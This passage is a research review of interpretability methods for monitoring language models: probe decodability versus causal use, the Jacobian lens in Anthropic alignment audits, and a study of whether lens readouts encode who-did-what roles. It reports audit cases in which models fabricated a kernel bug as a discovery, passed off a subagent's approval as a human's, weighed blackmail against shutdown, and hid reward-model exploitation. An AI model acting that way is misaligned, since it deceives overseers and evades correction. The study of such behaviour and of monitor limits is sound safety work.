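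We don't know how the successful models do this, because their activations are not public. They might combine "Alice" and "prepares" into a single vector, keep each pair in its own slot, or put one fact on "food" and the other on the full stop. In the tests, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. A model that can do so will often split such a sentence into two, which removes the problem.

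### Information that is available and information that is used

In these experiments, information is available if a probe can recover it from the activations, and used if changing it changes what the model does. Whether the model uses available information depends on the task. For example, the copy of Alice's trait on Bob's tokens affects the model's judgements about conflict but not about whether anyone is tall.

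Other studies have found similar gaps between what probes can read from a model's activations and what affects its output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that probes on models trained on bracket sequences could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the output.

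A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the count, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations. A probe's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe closer to those used for monitoring, which detects truth in Gemma 2 9B while the model follows an instruction to judge factual statements falsely. They divided the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features twice, by how closely they matched the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features from both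 lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, while removing features that matched only the probe flipped 6%. When they chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. Removing random features flipped 1%.

Even the features the model used did not control its honesty. In one test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", but did not make the model more accurate.

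A model may also use one version of a fact in its report and another in its reasoning. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule for which of two people should get it. Changing one small set of directions always changed the colour the model reported but never the recipient. Changing a different set always changed the recipient, and changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. These were single training runs, and the separation was less clean in a second model, where changing the first set changed the recipient 49% of the time. Still, a probe that correctly predicts what a model will report could miss a change in the information the model acts on.

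### Consequences for a monitor

Suppose Alice's description comes just before Bob's, and a probe for dishonesty reads a token about Bob. Let *c* be the direction for "the current character is dishonest" and *q* the direction for "the preceding character is dishonest". In the simplest case, where *c* and *q* are perpendicular and each trait has strength one, the readings are as follows.

| Who is dishonest | Reading along *c* | Reading along *q* | Reading along *c* + *q* |
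|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe trained only on current characters learns *c* and misses Alice. A probe trained to respond to both cases can learn *c* + *q*, which detects both but does not distinguish them. As with the emotion vectors, a monitor has to read the two directions separately and identify which character is current.

If an assistant describes its own plan to mislead someone and then summarizes an email from Kyle, the representation of its dishonesty may move from *c* to *q*. The reading along *c* would then drop because the subject changed, even though the plan had not. Nobody has tested this with an assistant's own plans, and the experiments on traits only suggest that it could happen.

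The two readings may also overlap more than the table suggests. In scenes with two objects, Steele and colleagues trained probes to read both objects' colours at a token naming one of them. The named object's colours were only 7 to 9 percentage points easier to decode than the other's, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. A colour that is easy to decode at one object's name may therefore belong to the other object.

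Feature dictionaries have a related problem. A feature for "the preceding character is dishonest" would be most active in descriptions of the next character, even if that character is honest. An automatic label based on those passages could be wrong about both the trait and its bearer.

Training can change how a model uses information without changing how the information is stored. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes on the tokens of a text transferred between the two versions with little loss, but probes at the position where the model forms its answer transferred less well. A probe that still works on the text after an update may therefore miss a change in how the model uses that information.

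Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that slots could help detect covert sycophancy, in which an assistant adopts the user's opinion while claiming to have reasoned independently. If the user's opinion is active on the assistant's tokens, it might be influencing the answer, but their experiments show that models routinely copy information about one character onto the next character's tokens, often without using it to answer the question. To show sycophancy, an auditor would also have to change the copied opinion and find that the assistant's answer changes with it.

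## The Jacobian lens in alignment audits

A probe can find only the concepts that researchers chose before training it, and an auditor looking for a hidden aim often doesn't know which concepts to choose. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which doesn't require choosing concepts in advance. It ranks every token in a model's vocabulary by how strongly an activation disposes the model to output it, now or later. The group developed it at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and applied it to transcripts from the company's audits.

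### From an activation to a list of words

A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the activation *h*ₗ(*t*) at layer *l* and token position *t*. The output is the final-layer activation *z*(*t*′) at that position or a later one. The table differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 text sequences:

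*J*ₗ = average of ∂*z*(*t*′)/∂*h*ₗ(*t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

This gives one fixed matrix per layer, which they then apply to any activation from that layer:

lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

The matrix *J*ₗ estimates the activation's effect on the final layer, and "norm" rescales the result. *W*ᵤ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words and word fragments. An older method, the logit lens, skips *J*ₗ and applies *W*ᵤ directly, which works less well in earlier layers.

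In a single prompt, the Jacobian reflects both the model's general disposition to mention a concept and how it uses the concept there. Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts to keep only the disposition. Suppose a small push in one direction makes the model more likely to write "the email is fake" in one prompt and "my report is fake" in another. Both effects raise the same score, so the lens has one direction for "fake", whatever the concept is bound to.

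The J-space consists of the activations that can be made by combining a few of these word directions. A point in the J-space has the form Σ *c*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *v*ᵢ is the direction for token *i*, no weight *c*ᵢ is negative, and only a few weights, typically up to 25, are above zero. To find an activation's J-space component, the researchers look for the closest sum of this form. This weighted sum of concepts has no role vectors, so no term represents who deceives whom.

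The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, so a model's bindings could easily be in the rest. But the component strongly influences reasoning. When the group asked Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the readout. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suggest in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that many of the 25 words in a Jacobian lens readout describe facets of one object or scene. A readout containing "fake", "false" and "fraud" may therefore refer to one thing or three separate things, and the list doesn't show which.

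### One word, four fakes

The word "fake" appears in the readouts from several of the audits. In one audit, Sonnet 4.5 plays the email assistant in the blackmail scenario. "Fake" and "fictional" appear in the readouts at positions early in the prompt, before the model has written anything.

In another example, an auditing agent invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever interested it, then returned invented search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The readout at a position inside the results included "fake", "injection", "false", "fraud" and "poison". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model recognized a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it reads.

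The other two cases come from Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model was asked to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system. After failing to find one, it decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. "Fake" appeared in the lens output at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception, and stayed active while the model went back and forth between fabricating the bug and making another honest attempt. In the other case, the model had a subagent (a second AI working under its direction) approve its action, then wrote a message presenting this as a human's approval. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it wrote the message.

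The researchers report these cases separately. The comparison below uses their descriptions but is not a claim they make.

| Model | Where "fake" appears | What is fake | Who faked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Early in the prompt | The whole situation | The people running the test |
| Opus 4.5 | Inside the search results | The search results | The auditing agent |
| Opus 4.6 | On "add", as it decides to insert a bug | The bug | The model |
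| Opus 4.6 | In its message about the approval | The human approval | The model |

An alarm on "fake" would go off in all four cases, but the model fabricates something only in the last two. In the first two, it recognizes that someone else has. A developer would welcome this if the model were recognizing a prompt injection, but less so if it were recognizing a test that depends on the model taking it seriously.

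Token position helps separate the cases, because the search results are text the model received and "add" is text it wrote. But position alone is not reliable, because a concept active on the model's own words can concern someone else, as with the emotion vectors. The Opus 4.5 transcript contains two fabrications, the search results and the progress in interpretability research that the model invented after ignoring them. If the lens had shown "fake" during that answer, it could have referred to either fabrication.

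A feature from a sparse autoencoder shows the same lack of specificity. The J-lens associates its direction with "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the feature was active both on the blackmail prompt and on hoax science papers, which have nothing to do with the model's own situation. Steering against the feature reduced how often the model called the blackmail scenario a test, from 28 of 50 runs to 10 of 50, so the feature does affect the model's judgement of the scenario.

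Interpreting other words in these audits depends just as much on the transcript. When Sonnet 4.5 reads that the company will shut the assistant down, "threat" and "survival" appear, which the researchers interpret as a threat to the assistant. Just before the assistant's turn to respond, "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" appear, which they interpret as the assistant considering coercion. Only the emails make it reasonable to interpret the assistant as the target of a threat in the first case and as considering one in the second.

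"Panic" appeared at the comma where Opus 4.6 began inventing a bug, and Gurnee and colleagues count it as an emotional reaction. But programmers call an operating system crash a "kernel panic", so the word may just reflect the programming task. In another audit, the model silently corrected a tool's wrong output, and "hiding" appeared before that output had arrived. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this word to the prompt, which described tool calls as private.

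They also built an automatic score for awareness of being tested, which compares the lens's scores for "fictional" and "simulation" with those for 100 unrelated words. On transcripts from audits of Opus 4.6, it separated positions that another interpretability tool had flagged as test-aware from unflagged ones with an AUROC of 0.853. They warn that a real conversation about works of fiction could also raise the score. Role-play might do the same, even in a real conversation where only the character is fictional, because "fictional" often ranked highly when Sonnet 4.5 began a turn as another character.

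### Whose suspicion the ablation removed

To test whether suspicion affected the model's behaviour in the blackmail scenario, the researchers collected words such as "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "benchmark" that ranked in the top 20 somewhere in six versions of the prompt. They removed the directions for these words at every token position, in the middle and later layers where the readouts are meaningful. They then compared 30 runs per version with and without the removal.

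| Outcome | Model unchanged | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| The model states in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

This is better evidence of whose assessment the words express than the list of words is. The emails present the affair and the shutdown as real. In unmodified runs, the assistant typically stated at the start of its reasoning that it was facing a test, and this statement almost disappeared in the modified runs. The words therefore contributed to an assessment that the assistant acted on, rather than only recording something in the emails.

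But the assistant's written reasoning, not the ablation, shows that it considered the scenario fake. From the ablation alone, an auditor would know only that removing a group of words made blackmail more likely. Similarly, steering towards "desperate" changed the blackmail rate without showing who was desperate.

The experiment also removed all the words together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of "fake". The researchers compared the result with an unchanged model and don't report removing an equal number of unrelated words in this scenario, so some of the 13 blackmail attempts could come from a more general disruption of the model's reasoning. Disruption is unlikely to explain everything, because stated suspicion fell from 71% to 3%. In most of the 167 runs without blackmail, the model still gave ethical reasons for declining, so suspicion was only one cause of its good behaviour.

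Even when a readout expresses the assistant's assessment, it may appear on someone else's words, just as the "terrified" vector was active on a user's cheerful message about a Tylenol overdose. In a similar prompt from the J-lens study, a user who has taken 8,000 mg writes that all their pain is gone. On the word "is", Sonnet 4.5's readout contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The readout from the base model, before post-training, contained "pain", "now" and "feels" on the same word. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors describe this in the *External commentary* as a change in point of view, from the user's properties to the assistant's possible reactions.

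The Jacobian lens doesn't show whose point of view a word reflects. For messages that mentioned a recent death, Gurnee and colleagues counted "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy" as the assistant's reactions. The sympathy is probably the assistant's, but the grief could be the user's.

### An aim or only a topic

A word can appear in the readout without naming one of the model's goals. In tests where the model copied out a sentence, mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to bring it into the readout on most trials, and telling the model not to think about the concept hardly reduced how often it appeared. To claim that a word reveals a goal, researchers therefore have to rule out that it appeared only because the prompt or the training made it a topic.

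Gurnee and colleagues examined two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained the first on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. Later safety training only partly corrected this. Gurnee and colleagues compared the model at all three stages with a baseline that had neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, they counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "secretly" and "hidden" ranked in the J-lens's top ten at the start of the response.

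One prompt asked for a program to check credit card numbers. The researchers forced the response to begin with "I" and read the lens there. The readout contained "fake", "fraud", "secretly" and "trick" at all three stages of the misbehaving model. On the same prompt, the baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt" instead, which suggests that the credit card topic alone did not produce the suspicious words. Across all 40 prompts, the baseline had almost none of them. They were also absent at every stage on prompts unrelated to coding, which fits the fact that this model misbehaves on coding tasks.

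These controls show that the words came from the training rather than from the prompts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also describes the model's malicious goal as evident in the J-space even when the model was not acting on it, but the evidence for that is weaker. The words were already common after training on the documents, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat, so they might reflect an association between coding and the cheating it had read about. They became more common after reinforcement learning and less common after safety training. A malicious goal would explain this pattern, but practice at cheating could also strengthen an association.

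The words were most common when the researchers read the lens at the forced "I". The researchers suggest that this may fit a disposition bound to the model's identity. They don't report the same test with "You" or "They" in place of "I". That comparison could show whether the result depends on the first person or would occur with any opening word.

The second model, from Marks and colleagues, had learned that reward models, which score another model's answers during training, have certain biases. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model had also learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the Jacobian lens's top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the hidden objective.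 The logit lens showed neither word in the misbehaving model.

The words can't have come from the topic of the prompt, which was an arithmetic question. But the model had learned both a belief about reward models and an aim that depended on it, and "reward" and "bias" are consistent with either. A more informative comparison would be a model that had learned the same facts about the biases but had no disposition to exploit them. The researchers don't report this comparison or any ablation of the suspicious words in either model.

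Another of their experiments shows why ablation would help. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it would write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the readout during uninterrupted tasks. On a test in which the model had to report on work containing a fabricated bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real. Removing the directions for 176 of these words brought the score back to 0.22 but made no difference to the original model.

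Words that enter the readout through training on text can therefore affect the model's behavior, which is a reason not to dismiss "secretly" and "reward" as mere associations. If removing those words reduced cheating or the exploitation of biases, auditors would have stronger evidence that the words are connected to the model's aim.

### A bag of concepts

Gurnee and colleagues describe the binding problem as a limitation of their method. A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that the concepts are present, "but not how they are bound together". They think the model may well organize its concepts into relations and roles that the lens can't show, and they leave finding that structure to future work. The lens also reads out only single tokens, which makes the problem worse because "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and "blackmail" only as the fragment "black".

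The group encountered the problem when it gave the lens to an AI auditing agent and told it to treat the words as "a bag of ideas, not a sentence". The agent had to judge 18 claims about six transcripts. On four of them, it did about as well as an agent using natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences.

The agent with the lens readouts did much worse on a transcript in which the model had seen a rule that rewards even numbers. A user then asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 42. The readouts included "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", but the agent found the evidence inconclusive on one claim, about whether the model registered that its answer had achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected a test. Its average score on this transcript was 4.5 out of 10, compared with 10 for the agent that had sentences. The reference answers came from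 an earlier study that used the autoencoders, which gave the agent with sentences an advantage.

An experimental extension called the oracle lens produces short phrases. On the blackmail emails, its output included "blackmail him by revealing" and "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". The first phrase includes the target of the blackmail but not the blackmailer. The second makes clear whose deletion it refers to. The extension requires training two additional models. The published examples contain no role-swapped pairs, so it isn't clear how reliably the phrases would assign roles.

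The main argument for the ordinary lens is that it takes little work to use. Once researchers have computed the matrices, a readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer and no further training, and a person can read the result directly. Gurnee and colleagues propose using it on large numbers of transcripts to flag some for review. They don't consider it sufficient for monitoring, partly because a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the J-space.

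This use is reasonable when the reviewer can find the bearer in the transcript, as in the four cases of "fake". It works less well for the models trained to misbehave. If "secretly" appears at the start of a response to an ordinary coding request, the transcript may not show who is hiding what from whom, and auditors need the lens most in such cases.

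## Testing whether the J-lens readout contains roles

A J-lens readout is a list of words, each with a strength, and the strengths could encode roles. If a model represented "doctor" more strongly when the doctor acts than when somebody acts on the doctor, a probe could learn the difference, even though a person would see the same words in both lists. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space has such structure. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues tested for it in *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), using sentences about who did what to whom.

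The motivating example contrasts a model that plans to deceive the user with a user who plans to deceive the model, but the experiments use people with ordinary occupations. They cover three open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. In these names, "12B" and "27B" give the size in billions of parameters, and "IT" marks a version that Google trained further to follow instructions.

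### Four sentences about a doctor

The sentences come in families of four. Each family has one target person and covers every combination of that person's two possible roles and two possible positions in the sentence. This is the paper's example, with the doctor as the target.

| Doctor's role | Doctor's position | Sentence | Log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | First | The doctor treated the lawyer. | +8.75 |
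| Agent | Second | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | +8.37 |
| Patient | First | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| Patient | Second | The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

After each sentence, the researchers asked "Who treated someone?" and had the model continue an answer that began with "The". The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to the probability of "lawyer". A positive value means the model gave "doctor" a higher probability than "lawyer". By this measure, the model answered correctly for all four sentences.

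In this family, neither being named first nor the passive voice alone predicts the doctor's role, so a probe that detected only one of them would be right half the time.

The main set uses three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. It has four constructions: active and passive sentences, cleft sentences (such as "It was the doctor who treated the nurse"), relative clauses, and datives, in which one person gives something to another. Each combination of pair and construction has 50 families, for a total of 600 families and 2,400 sentences per model.

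### Reading roles from part of an activation

At a layer about three quarters of the way through each model, the researchers divided the activation into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component combines 16 lens directions, chosen one at a time to fit the activation as well as possible. They trained a linear probe on each part to tell whether the target was the agent or the patient. The table gives each probe's accuracy at the end of the sentence when tested on a pair of people it was trained on. Guessing would score 0.5.

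| Model | Full stream | Remainder without the J-space component | 16 random directions | J-space component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.643 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.589 | 0.573 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.590 | 0.574 |

The random directions matter because comparing the lens directions with the full stream would be unfair. Qwen's activation has 5,120 entries, so a probe limited to 16 directions might do badly whatever those directions represented. A probe on 16 random directions uses a similarly small part of the activation, chosen without regard to content. It still scores above 0.5, probably because role affects so many entries that almost any sample contains a trace of it. If the lens directions represented roles, they should do better than the random ones. They did slightly worse, by 0.056 on Qwen and 0.016 on each Gemma model.

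The random set is not an exact match for the lens's directions, because the lens selects new directions for every sentence while the random set stays fixed. But the result for the remainder supports the same conclusion. Removing the J-space component lowered accuracy by at most 0.026, so almost all of the model's information about roles is available outside that component.

Dawlah and colleagues also checked whether a better probe would find roles in the J-space. Tensor-product binding multiplies a role by its filler, and a linear probe can't multiply entries, so they tried a quadratic probe, which can. They also varied the penalty on large weights. The best J-space result was 0.645, but the random directions improved too, to between 0.678 and 0.724.

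Some of their other checks are less reassuring. To show that the result doesn't depend on the layer or the choice of random directions, they report accuracies of around 0.32 on Gemma-3-12B. These are far from the 0.573 and 0.589 in the main comparison, and they match the scores from a different test, discussed below, in which every probe did worse than chance. Stable scores on that test are little evidence that the main result is stable.

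The top words in the readouts were a mix of tokenizer noise and grammatical terms. The grammatical terms included "sentence", "noun", "pronoun" and "Passive" on Gemma-3-27B-IT, and "verb" and "ambiguous" on Qwen. "Passive" helps a reader identify the roles if they also know which person the sentence names first, but a list of words doesn't show the order of the names.

### From one pair of people to another

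The high accuracies for the full stream show only that a probe can learn something like "Is the doctor the agent?" for a doctor and a nurse it was trained on. In "The doctor treated the nurse", the doctor is the agent and the nurse is the patient, so the correct label depends on which of them is the target. A probe that reads only the end of the sentence gets no information about which one that is, so it could reach 0.98 only if the target in each pair was nearly always the same person.

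To see whether probes learn anything more general, the researchers trained them on two pairs and tested them on the third. Accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283 for the full stream, 0.281 for the remainder and 0.320 for the J-space component.

Tensor-product binding explains part of this poor transfer. Like the probe for model and user that failed on the auditor and client, a probe trained on doctors and nurses depends on how those two differ as well as on the roles. It will fail on a driver and a passenger if their representations don't differ along the same line. A probe trained on particular people could therefore fail on others even if the model used exactly the same role vectors for everyone, so poor transfer is not evidence that the model lacks a general code for roles.

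But this account predicts accuracy of about 0.5, and 0.283 is well below that. Reversing all of that probe's answers would give 71.7% accuracy, so the probe is evidently responding to something related to role in the new pair, but with the sign reversed.

For tensor-product binding to produce this result, the difference within the third pair would have to point against the direction learned from the other two. That could happen by accident for one pair, but for it to happen whichever pair the researchers held out, the three differences would have to point away from one another, like three arrows 120 degrees apart. This seems unlikely, because the doctor, the teacher and the driver are each in some sense the person in charge, so the differences are probably somewhat similar.

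The J-space score was also 0.320 on all three models. This agreement between different networks suggests that the cause lies in the sentences or the training procedure. Dawlah and colleagues likewise attribute the reversal to the probing set-up, but they don't identify which part of it is responsible. Until someone does, the accuracies of 0.975 to 0.989 show that the activation distinguishes the roles of familiar people, but they show little about how.

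Denning and colleagues found that vectors at the end of a sentence followed syntax more than roles in older models. They warned that a classifier can combine noun order with the presence of "by" instead of using roles, so they tested their classifiers on sentence structures absent from the training data. High accuracy within a pair doesn't rule out such a shortcut.

### The same test at the person's name

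The researchers repeated the transfer test on the activation at the target's own word, such as "doctor". The activation's position then identifies which person the label is about.

| Model | Full stream | Remainder without the J-space component | 16 random directions | J-space component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.594 | 0.626 | 0.713 | 0.524 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.644 | 0.603 | 0.613 | 0.514 |
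| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.601 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.510 |

The highest possible accuracy on active and passive sentences is 0.75, so scores of around 0.6 are less weak than they look. Denning and colleagues point out that a model that reads from left to right can represent a whole sentence only at its last token. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" both begin with "The doctor", so the activation at "doctor" is identical in both, and any probe must get one of them wrong. When the doctor comes second, the model has already processed the verb, so a perfect probe would always be right. Averaging the two positions gives (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

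If the other constructions have the same ceiling, the full-stream probe scores 38% to 58% of the way from chance to the best possible score. This is better evidence than the sentence-end results for a code that marks the agent role regardless of which person fills it. The J-space component shows almost no sign of this code.

On Qwen, probes trained on 16 random directions transferred to new pairs much better than probes trained on the full stream that contains them, with accuracies of 0.713 and 0.594. A probe with access to all 5,120 entries probably fits details of the training pairs that don't apply to new ones. Accuracy on a new pair therefore depends on how the probe was trained as well as on what the activation contains, which is another reason to compare the J-space with something of similar size.

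### Steering towards a role

Decoding shows what a probe can recover. To find out whether the model uses these directions, Dawlah and colleagues steered it.

The researchers estimated a direction for each person in two ways. The simpler method subtracts the average activation when the person is the patient from the average when the person is the agent. With activations from the end of the sentence, this method gave unstable directions that didn't affect the model's answers. The other method calculates which small change to the activation would most increase the model's preference for naming that person when asked who acted, then averages the result over many examples. They used the second method's directions for the main steering test.

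Like the J-lens, the second method averages how small changes affect the model's words, but the J-lens averages over general text. The second method's formula uses the whole activation and does not confine the resulting direction to the J-space. The experiment therefore tests a direction closely related to the lens directions, not the J-space itself, although the paper calls it a workspace direction.

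Steering along this direction changed the answers. On Gemma-3-12B, steering a person's representation towards "agent" raised the log-odds of naming that person by 0.94, and steering it towards "patient" lowered them by 0.99. Steering with the same strength along a random direction changed them by 0.01.

This could mean that the model now treats the doctor as the agent, or that it has become more inclined to say "doctor" whatever the sentence describes. The binding score is meant to distinguish these cases. In the family above, the average log-odds are 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. The other rows below are invented.

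| Push | Doctor is agent | Doctor is patient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.56 | −1.69 | 10.25 |
| Makes "doctor" a likelier answer everywhere | 9.56 | −0.69 | 10.25 |
| Makes "doctor" a less likely answer everywhere | 7.56 | −2.69 | 10.25 |
| Makes the doctor more of an agent where the doctor was the patient | 8.56 | 1.31 | 7.25 |
| Makes the doctor more of a patient where the doctor was the agent | 5.56 | −1.69 | 7.25 |

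The score is −(Δ*G*₊ + Δ*G*₋)/2, where Δ*G*₊ is the change in the gap after a push towards "agent" and Δ*G*₋ is the change after a push towards "patient". Pushes that affect every answer equally give a score of 0. If the pushes change the role and each lowers the gap by 3, the score is −(−3 − 3)/2 = 3.

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the real scores at the person's name were slightly below zero, so the gap widened a little. For comparison, the researchers also used the direction for somebody absent from the sentence, such as a chef.

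| Strength of push | Shift in log-odds | Score, person in the sentence | Score, absent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.328 | −0.013 | −0.016 |
| 128 | 0.645 | −0.057 | −0.056 |
| 256 | 1.255 | −0.181 | −0.216 |

The chef has no role in a sentence about a doctor and a lawyer, so any effect of pushing the chef's direction on the gap must come from a general disturbance to the activation, not from a change in roles. Pushing the doctor's direction had about the same effect as pushing the chef's at every strength. Without this control, the growth from −0.013 to −0.181 as the push got stronger might have looked like a real effect on binding. Scores on the other two models were also no further from zero than the control's, although on Qwen the push didn't reliably move the answers in the intended direction.

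However, the binding score can miss a change to the role itself. Suppose a model records roles on a scale, with agents at +1 and patients at −1, and the log-odds rise in proportion. A push of 0.5 along the scale moves the doctor to 1.5 in the agent sentences and to −0.5 in the patient sentences. The log-odds shift by the same amount in both, so the gap between them stays the same and the score is 0. The score detects such a change only if pushing a person towards "agent" has less effect when that person is already an agent.

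The edits may also have been too weak. To check, the researchers swapped the lens components for two people, turning "doctor" into "nurse", and looked for a change of at least 0.05 in the probability of the other person's name. The changes were 0.0012 on Qwen, 0.0048 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.0001 on Gemma-3-27B-IT, so the check failed on every model.

Swaps of this kind can work. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" as the sport Claude Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen, the model reported rugby. Across many categories, the replacement was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. But they made the swap at all token positions, while Dawlah and colleagues edited one position at one layer. By three quarters of the way through the network, later tokens may already have copied the relevant information from "doctor". *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*,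 which Anthropic invited, adds that lens directions are noisy and that the noise probably matters more for interventions than for reading. Dawlah and colleagues accept that their steering result could mean either that the direction has nothing to do with binding or that the edit was too weak to affect it.

### Removing the J-space

In the last experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions from the activation at one token and measured how much worse the model became at saying who acted. This edit might worsen the model's answers to any question about the sentence, so they also asked it which of the two people matched a professional cue. The binding-specific deficit is the share of its margin that the model loses on the role question minus the share it loses on this recall question. If the model lost 30% of its margin on the role question and 2% on the recall question,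 the deficit would be 0.28.

| Model and edited token | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit | Deficit, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, person's name | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, sentence end | 0.790 | 0.792 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| Gemma-3-12B, person's name | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B, sentence end | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
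| Gemma-3-27B-IT, person's name | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT, sentence end | 0.990 | 0.991 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Qwen is the clearest negative case. Removing the lens directions at the person's name changed the size of the activation about five times as much as removing random ones, yet the model's answers about roles hardly suffered. (Even before the edit, Qwen named the right person only 79% of the time, although a probe could read the role from its activations with 98.9% accuracy.)

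On Gemma-3-27B-IT, removal at the person's name did specific damage. The researchers repeated this with the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens. *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) introduced this variant, which treats certain nonlinear steps as constants when tracing effects backwards through the network. This reduces the error that accumulates from layer to layer, and the main improvement is in early layers. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared in the R-lens readout at layer 2 but not in the J-lens readout until layer 14.

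The R-lens gave a deficit of 0.280, and a J-lens built to match it gave 0.299, so the finding doesn't depend on one set of lens files. But this confirmation is weaker than it may appear. The R-lens ranks vocabulary words just as the J-lens does, although Dawlah and colleagues describe it as identifying relations between concepts. They also applied it at a late layer, where the two lenses differ least.

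The paper counts Gemma-3-12B as showing no binding-specific damage, but its deficit at the person's name was 0.273, almost the same as the larger model's. The researchers set this result aside because recall accuracy also fell and because accuracy on the two questions differed by more than 0.02 before the edit, which broke a condition they had fixed in advance. These problems make the result hard to interpret, but they don't show that there was no damage. For Gemma-3-27B-IT, the researchers report 0.990 for roles and say that recall accuracy held at 0.920. If recall also started near 0.920, the positive result fails the same condition.

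The researchers suggest that the effect on Gemma-3-27B-IT could come from its size or its instruction tuning, since they take the other two to be base models. But Qwen3.6-27B is also post-trained, according to its model card, which Mirai reproduces alongside its compressed version of the model. Qwen has the same nominal size as Gemma-3-27B-IT but shows no deficit. A difference between the Gemma and Qwen families would fit the figures better, especially if the result for the smaller Gemma model is real.

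Removing the J-space damages answers about roles even though a probe finds almost no roles there, which is puzzling. The lens directions may represent the person, and the model may need them to connect the person with a role stored elsewhere. In the two sentences that begin with "The doctor", the edit at "doctor" can't remove the role, because nothing has settled the role by that point. But recall also depends on who the people are, and it hardly suffered on this model, so loss of identity is at best part of the explanation. Separate results for first and second position would help to settle this.

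### What a different readout might show

The failed strength check doesn't affect the decoding result, because decoding doesn't rely on any edit. On these sentences, the J-space component lacks the role information that the rest of the activation contains. A monitor that read only the lens output would therefore respond similarly to a sentence and its role-swapped counterpart, even when the model could distinguish them.

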